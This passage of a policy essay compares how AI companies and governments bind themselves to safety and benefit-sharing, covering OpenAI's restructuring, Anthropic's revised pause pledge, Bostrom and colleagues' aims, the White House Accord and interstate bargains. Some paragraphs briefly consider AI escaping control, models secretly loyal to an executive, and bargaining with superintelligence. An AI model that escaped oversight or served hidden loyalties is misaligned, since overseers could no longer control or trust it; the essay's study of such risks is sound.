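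The new terms benefit the public in one clear way: the foundation now has money before AGI arrives, as Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone*. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. But the warrant, which is meant to share the gains, may make AI less safe. Not For Private Gain warns that it could make the foundation favour speed over caution. A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, and the foundation's own safety committee decides whether to hold back a model whose release might help achieve that growth.

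### Who could hold OpenAI to its promises

OpenAI's stated beneficiary is all of humanity, which can't easily go to court. OpenAI is registered in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held there. Because OpenAI wanted both officials to accept its restructuring, they could demand something in return.

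Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had much less success when he sued over its change from a nonprofit into a profit-seeking business. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its original commitments (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict does little to show whether a founder's promise binds a company.

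The attorneys general negotiated mainly over control and safety. Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), the foundation appoints the company's directors, who may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before it changes the company's mission or lets control pass to someone else. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Delaware hired a financial adviser to check that the nonprofit got a fair deal, but neither state restored the caps. OpenAI's safety commitments therefore came out of the restructuring easier to enforce than its original promise to share.

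The people who have to use these powers may still have divided loyalties. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics one year after the deal. The second of the two who don't, Paul Christiano, who proposed the strategy-stealing assumption, joined about six weeks before the deadline for the appointment. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year.

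### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Safety promises have the same problem when only the company that made them can enforce them. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

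The change removes the pledge when the race is close, which is when society would need it most, judging by the race models. Anthropic could still choose to pause, but nobody outside the company had a contract that required it to keep the old policy. OpenAI's arrangement is somewhat stronger, because the company can't abolish its safety committee's power to halt a release without breaking its agreement with California. However, the committee has no fixed obligation to use that power.

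### Why some commitments lasted

Making a promise early helps, but it wasn't enough for either AI company. OpenAI adopted its profit cap when its new company employed about 100 people, and Anthropic made its pledge in 2023, yet both weakened their commitments well before anyone had built AGI. Alaska's savings have lasted better because politicians can't spend them without asking voters to change the constitution. The yearly dividend lacks that protection, and it shrank in the first serious budget crisis. Fuel suppliers can enforce a nuclear bargain for as long as the customer needs fuel.

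An outside party with leverage can also use it against a promise. SoftBank could withhold its money until OpenAI restructured, and the attorneys general could object until they got concessions. Investors will have this leverage again whenever OpenAI needs money. The attorneys general gave up much of theirs when they let the restructuring go ahead, and now depend mostly on the courts.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. He accuses them of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about their safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found. The case shows that a government can sue a developer it has just made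 a deal with, though Bonta is relying on general state laws, not on OpenAI's promise to share.

California also has a lot to lose from being strict with AI companies. Those in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A state that depends on an industry's revenue may hesitate to confront it, as oil states have hesitated to confront the companies that fund them. The lawsuit suggests that this dependence hasn't yet stopped California from confronting the AI industry.

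Malaysians are in a weaker position. Delaware's attorney general represents them as part of humanity, but only Delaware voters elect her, and she has no duty to get Malaysia a dividend. If Malaysia's fund owned shares in an AI company, it could at least go to court as a shareholder.

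## Policy programmes that pursue safety and sharing together

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) connects safety with sharing by arguing that fairness requires that everyone exposed to the risks of superintelligence also get part of the benefits if things go well. This includes people who own no part of the project and never agreed to it, such as a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn favour compensating people for the risk itself, because those killed in a catastrophe cannot be compensated afterwards.

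### Twelve aims for governing superintelligence

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those priorities are now, rather than defending a particular political theory. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from many different starting points. It leads them to twelve aims in four groups.

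| Group | Aims |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Rapid progress towards safe superintelligence; good safety techniques and caution; drastic stabilising measures if the alternative is catastrophe; little chaos or conflict |
| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone exposed to the risk; a small share of resources for any cause that people oppose only because of its cost; continuity in who holds wealth and power |
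| Population | No mistreatment of digital minds that can feel; coordinated limits on creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding; fast decisions; rules that can adapt |

The population aims affect any scheme that allocates votes or benefits per person. If a digital mind had a vote and could copy itself once a day, and every copy did the same, the copies would outnumber 20 million human voters in 25 days. Bostrom and colleagues see three choices for a democracy in that position. It could deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let people buy political power by paying for copies. A fund that paid every citizen an equal dividend would have the same problem.

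Their case for a guaranteed minimum rests partly on abundance. Paying each of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018 an income of $40,000 a year would cost about $300 trillion annually, several times what the world then produced. If the world economy doubled six times, the same payment would take roughly 5% of output. At that point, whether a very rich state gave anything would matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 1%.

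Safety and universal benefit are separate aims in this framework, and neither is a condition for the other. Better safety reduces the risk that everyone bears, and the benefit compensates people for the risk that remains. Bostrom and colleagues don't say how large the compensation should be. In the growth calculations, a risk could be too large for any payment to offset, so compensation can supplement safety work but can't replace it.

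Some of the aims also conflict. Preventing a catastrophe might require intensive global surveillance, or one actor powerful enough to impose order, while continuity requires avoiding needless concentration of power. Bostrom and colleagues note that the minimum for everyone could be secured either by many actors who each have some influence or by one very powerful and generous actor. The first is much less risky. If a single ruler has a 50% chance of being generous, everyone else has a 50% chance of getting nothing. If five independent actors can each fund the minimum and each have the same 50% chance of being generous, the chance that none of them does so is about 3%.

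The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig objects to treating superintelligence as a technological problem of control. He thinks this approach makes questionable assumptions about how intelligent agents behave, and that trying to control a superintelligence might even cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. He expects the real problem to be political, because people and other intelligent agents will be able to harm each other and will need a way to live together in peace.

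Bostrom and colleagues also discuss politics at length, but mostly how to divide power and wealth among people, and they still want techniques that make a superintelligence behave as intended. If Totschnig is right, people may also have to offer the machines acceptable terms, as Salib and Goldstein propose with AI property rights. Totschnig's alternative depends on people and machines being vulnerable to each other. A superintelligence with nothing to fear from people would have little reason to bargain with them, so controlling its aims before it became that powerful would matter more.

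### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026 OpenAI published a twelve-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". According to The Decoder, its main recommendations include a public wealth fund that would pass proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens, higher capital gains taxes on top earners, and corporate taxes on AI earnings. OpenAI also wants governments to treat access to AI as basic to economic life, like literacy or electricity. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI also proposes faster safety-net programmes and electricity grid development.

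These are suggestions for governments and do not bind OpenAI. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that presents the paper, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". A legislature would have to decide who pays into the fund, what it may own and who may spend from it.

The fund would also have to be enormous. If it paid out 4% of its assets each year, every $1 trillion would pay each of 340 million Americans about $118 a year. Matching the $1,000 per person a year that Sanders expects from his own plan would take about $8.5 trillion.

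The fund's holdings would affect safety as well as income. If it held equal stakes in every large developer, it would have no reason to favour one of them in the race, and it could vote for caution at all of them. But it would need voting shares to have any influence, and it would still lose income if the whole industry slowed down.

Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* calls OpenAI's paper marketing copy presented as policy proposals. One of its examples is a section on how policymakers should help workers start companies with AI, which gives no role to state or federal government. OpenAI presents the paper as a starting point that others can challenge or refine through the democratic process. OpenAI received more than 400 responses and offered research grants of up to $100,000, though it chooses who gets them.

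The proposed tax on AI earnings would cost OpenAI money, while universal access would bring it customers and a better grid would bring it electricity. Legislators can adopt the costly proposals without adopting those that benefit the company. The critics' suspicion would look much more justified if OpenAI lobbied hard for the grid but let the tax proposal be dropped.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

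Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for binding rules in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before anyone may fly in them. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

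Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator to review it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

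The framework is less definite about blocking releases than the essay is. It offers several options and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter one. Under one option, an agency could act only if required work was missing or poorly done, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency couldn't act on its own judgement of the danger, which would make it harder for officials to punish a company for political reasons but would also make a great deal depend on the evaluator.

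Anthropic recognises that companies might shop around for lenient evaluators. Suppose each evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model, and a developer can privately try three and publish the most favourable review. If the evaluators' mistakes are independent, a dangerous model passes about 49% of the time. If an agency instead assigns one evaluator at random, which is one of Anthropic's suggestions, the model passes 20% of the time.

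Government testers could be overstretched too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework that requires CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model under that plan, and a developer could release it if testing wasn't finished by a deadline. If the agency had enough staff to test only half of the new models in time, developers could release the other half untested.

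The sharing half of Anthropic's programme varies with the level of unemployment. Its summary page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which has the same title as Amodei's essay, describes responses to three levels.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants; wage insurance for people who move to lower-paid jobs; personal capital accounts that may hold stakes in AI companies |
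| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits; help for particular industries; incentives for firms to replace workers gradually |
| Unprecedented | New taxes, and possibly a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or shares for the public |

The most generous measures would therefore arrive after people had lost their work and much of their bargaining power. A legislature could reduce this problem by passing the law now and letting payments start automatically at a set level of unemployment. That could still fail if the trigger depended only on unemployment, because people might keep their jobs while their pay fell. Anthropic wants governments to watch wages and labour's share of income as well. It has also committed $200 million to economic policy research and $150 million to a fellowship programme.

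The safety and sharing halves of the US programme are independent of each other. A company would not owe the public more for passing every safety test, or face easier tests for paying a new AI tax.

*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a review in *The Decoder*, describes the essay as more a national strategy than a plan for everyone. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic's framework would have developers report attempts to copy their models through distillation. Both measures have security reasons, and both would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. However, Anthropic would also have to follow the testing rules, and smaller companies would be exempt. Amodei rejects the idea that AI companies need "better marketing". He thinks people worry about AI because they correctly see its risks, and that companies owe them openness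 about those risks.

### The White House Accord

Unlike the companies' proposals, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has already taken effect, but it is much less demanding. President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, which quotes the four commitments, each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the rest.

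None of the four commitments concerns who gets the gains. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both keep their word and learn very different things about their models. Enforcement is up to the companies. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, contrasts the president's description of this approach as "self-policing" with his June order, which set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release.

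Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. It does at least present every major American lab with the same basic promises, and its text acknowledges that governments may later turn them into law. A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, which would be an early chance to propose such a law.

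Of the American plans, only Amodei's proposal for an international coalition of democracies makes sharing depend on safety.

| Plan | On safety | On sharing | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's US frameworks | Outside tests for four dangers, and possibly a power to block releases | More help as unemployment rises | A government agency and the courts |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits, a board committee | No commitment | Each company |
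| Amodei's coalition | Shared standards for members | Trade, chips and other benefits for members | Member states, by excluding others |

### Benefits in return for safety

Amodei wants the coalition to start with democracies and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, coordinate their safety rules and reject the use of AI for repression. In return, they would get help with defence, faster access to AI's economic benefits and measures such as quicker approval of new medicines. Outsiders would find it harder to get chips.

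Malaysia could gain a lot from joining. But each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so Malaysia would have no vote on what an American company trained or released. The coalition would share benefits, such as money, medicines or the use of a model, more than the power to inspect a system, vote on its release or stop it. A country that has only the benefits can lose them, as Anthropic's foreign users did in June.

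Other international proposals use benefits to attract countries that aren't leading in AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that a treaty could offer these countries AI resources and technology as a reason to join. Leading states might like the arrangement because it could give their companies a larger share of the world market. That motive makes the offer more believable, but countries that accept it could end up as dependent customers instead of partners.

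Safety rules can also increase access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) observes that developers may refuse to export powerful technology to countries whose rules they consider inconsistent or unsuitable. Common standards would remove that obstacle, although people would still need computing power, internet access and training to use the technology.

The promises vary widely in their wording. A draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would require countries to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI around the world. The treaty article containing this promise specifies no amount, and a country could hold talks for decades without sharing any benefits and still comply. The nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament has the same weakness.

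*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint international AI project, a global moratorium on other advanced AI, and a formal mechanism to divide the benefits fairly among member states. Countries that would otherwise have no say could influence the direction of AI development, but they might not have access to the project's internal research, which would make it hard for them to judge what they were voting on.

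*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how members of a "CERN for AI", a joint project named after the European physics laboratory, could withhold investment if the project worried them. This would give the largest funders influence, but work could continue if a country that paid 2% of the budget left. The paper also warns that putting AI under a single organisation could, in the worst case, help an oppressive government monopolise it.

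### A bargain between two states

Suppose a leading state asks a smaller one to give up its programme for training frontier models. The programme costs the leader $15 billion a year, because it speeds up the race and adds to the danger. The smaller state thinks the programme is worth $6 billion a year to itself. Any yearly payment between those amounts leaves both better off, and they agree on $10 billion. The leader also promises access to its best public model and a vote on major releases. (All the figures are invented.)

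| Promise | What the other side can check | How the promise could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The smaller state stops training large models | Power use, chip deliveries and known data centres | It trains in secret, or better algorithms let it use fewer chips |
| The leader pays | Whether the money arrives | It stops paying once the smaller state cannot easily restart |
| The leader provides a model | How well that model works | It keeps a much better one for itself, or cuts off access |
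| The leader shares decisions about releases | Votes on public releases | It uses a model internally without asking |

The payment is the easiest promise to check but not the easiest to enforce. If the leader stops paying, it saves $10 billion a year immediately and doesn't start losing $15 billion a year until the smaller state's programme is running again. The smaller state can also cheat by restarting its programme in secret, which gives it $16 billion a year until inspectors catch it and $6 billion a year afterwards, instead of a steady $10 billion.

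Both temptations depend on how long the leader will need the agreement. The leader may eventually get so far ahead that the smaller state's programme no longer matters to it, and it will then stop paying in any case. The table does not include interest.

| Time until the leader no longer needs the deal | The leader gains by defaulting if a restart takes longer than | The smaller state gains by cheating if detection takes longer than |
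|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 3.3 years | 4 years |
| 5 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 8 months | 10 months |

Rapid AI progress therefore makes the bargain harder for both sides to keep. It also creates a conflict over what "giving up" the programme means. The leader wants the smaller state to dismantle its data centres, because idle ones could be restarted, but the smaller state wants to keep them in working order, because only its ability to restart them makes the leader keep its side of the bargain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open what recourse countries would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke such an agreement.

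The two states could proceed in stages, with the smaller one closing a tenth of its capacity each time the leader pays a tenth of an agreed total. Neither could gain much by cheating at any one stage. Once the last data centre closed, however, the smaller state would have its money but no protection for its later income, its access or its vote.

The agreement would last longer if the leader shared some power over its own programme. The leader could place part of its computing capacity in the smaller state, or build its system so that large training runs needed approval from both. Breaking the agreement would then harm the leader immediately, and the smaller state wouldn't need a rival programme. But the smaller state could also use its approval to demand more money, and thieves would have another site to steal the model from. The leader might accept these drawbacks while it still feared a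 rival, but would have much less reason to do so later.

### Measures that help both goals

Outside audits can both make AI safer and reveal whether a few people are using it to gain power, depending on what the auditors look for. Anthropic's framework has them study biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. A model secretly loyal to a chief executive might pass, because it could be under that person's full control and pose none of the other dangers. Forethought's proposed audits for secret loyalties would cover much of what the framework leaves out. But a government could abuse vague political tests, so the law would have to define the tests narrowly and let courts review them.

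Auditors and courts will also need capable AI of their own. Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as good as what the government uses against them. Bostrom and colleagues similarly suggest that if AI becomes able to persuade almost anyone of almost anything, a person's consent might count only if they had a qualified AI adviser. The small state in the bargain would need the same protection when it negotiated with the leader.

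Extending the idea to legislatures and auditors would help them find dangerous behaviour as well as unlawful orders. It would work less well if they got their AI from the company they were supposed to oversee, since both systems could have the same hidden fault or loyalty. They would need at least two independent suppliers. They would also need strong security, because every additional copy of a powerful model is another that someone could steal.

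Limits on secret use serve both safety and sharing, because someone planning to seize power would want to use the best model without others knowing, and an AI system that had escaped control would be hardest to stop where nobody was watching. Anthropic wants companies' risk reports to cover much riskier internal models as well as the models they sell. Six months is a long time between reports when models improve this quickly, so it would help if companies also issued a brief notice whenever they started using a much more capable system.

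Governments need such limits too. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models under his June order, and objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government priority access. Officials have good reasons to hide the details of a software flaw or a weapon, but much weaker reasons to hide which agencies get a model early, what they use it for, and who checks them.

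### Measures that trade one goal for the other

Closing the smaller state's programme, denying chips to outsiders and merging several projects into one would all make AI easier to monitor but would reduce competition. Giving other countries votes in the project can partly make up for the lost competition, but only if those countries can see what the project is doing and stop it.

If companies have incentives to replace workers with AI gradually, workers have time to find other jobs and companies have time to notice faults, but customers wait longer for cheaper services. Amodei would let regulators approve medicines faster by accepting AI predictions in place of some tests once the methods are proven. Patients would benefit from AI sooner, but with some risk that a prediction was wrong.

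The emergency measures that Bostrom and colleagues consider are the most dangerous of these trades. Surveillance strong enough to find everyone building a doomsday device would also find everyone organising a protest. A government might promise to end the surveillance after the emergency, but by then opponents could find it very hard to organise.
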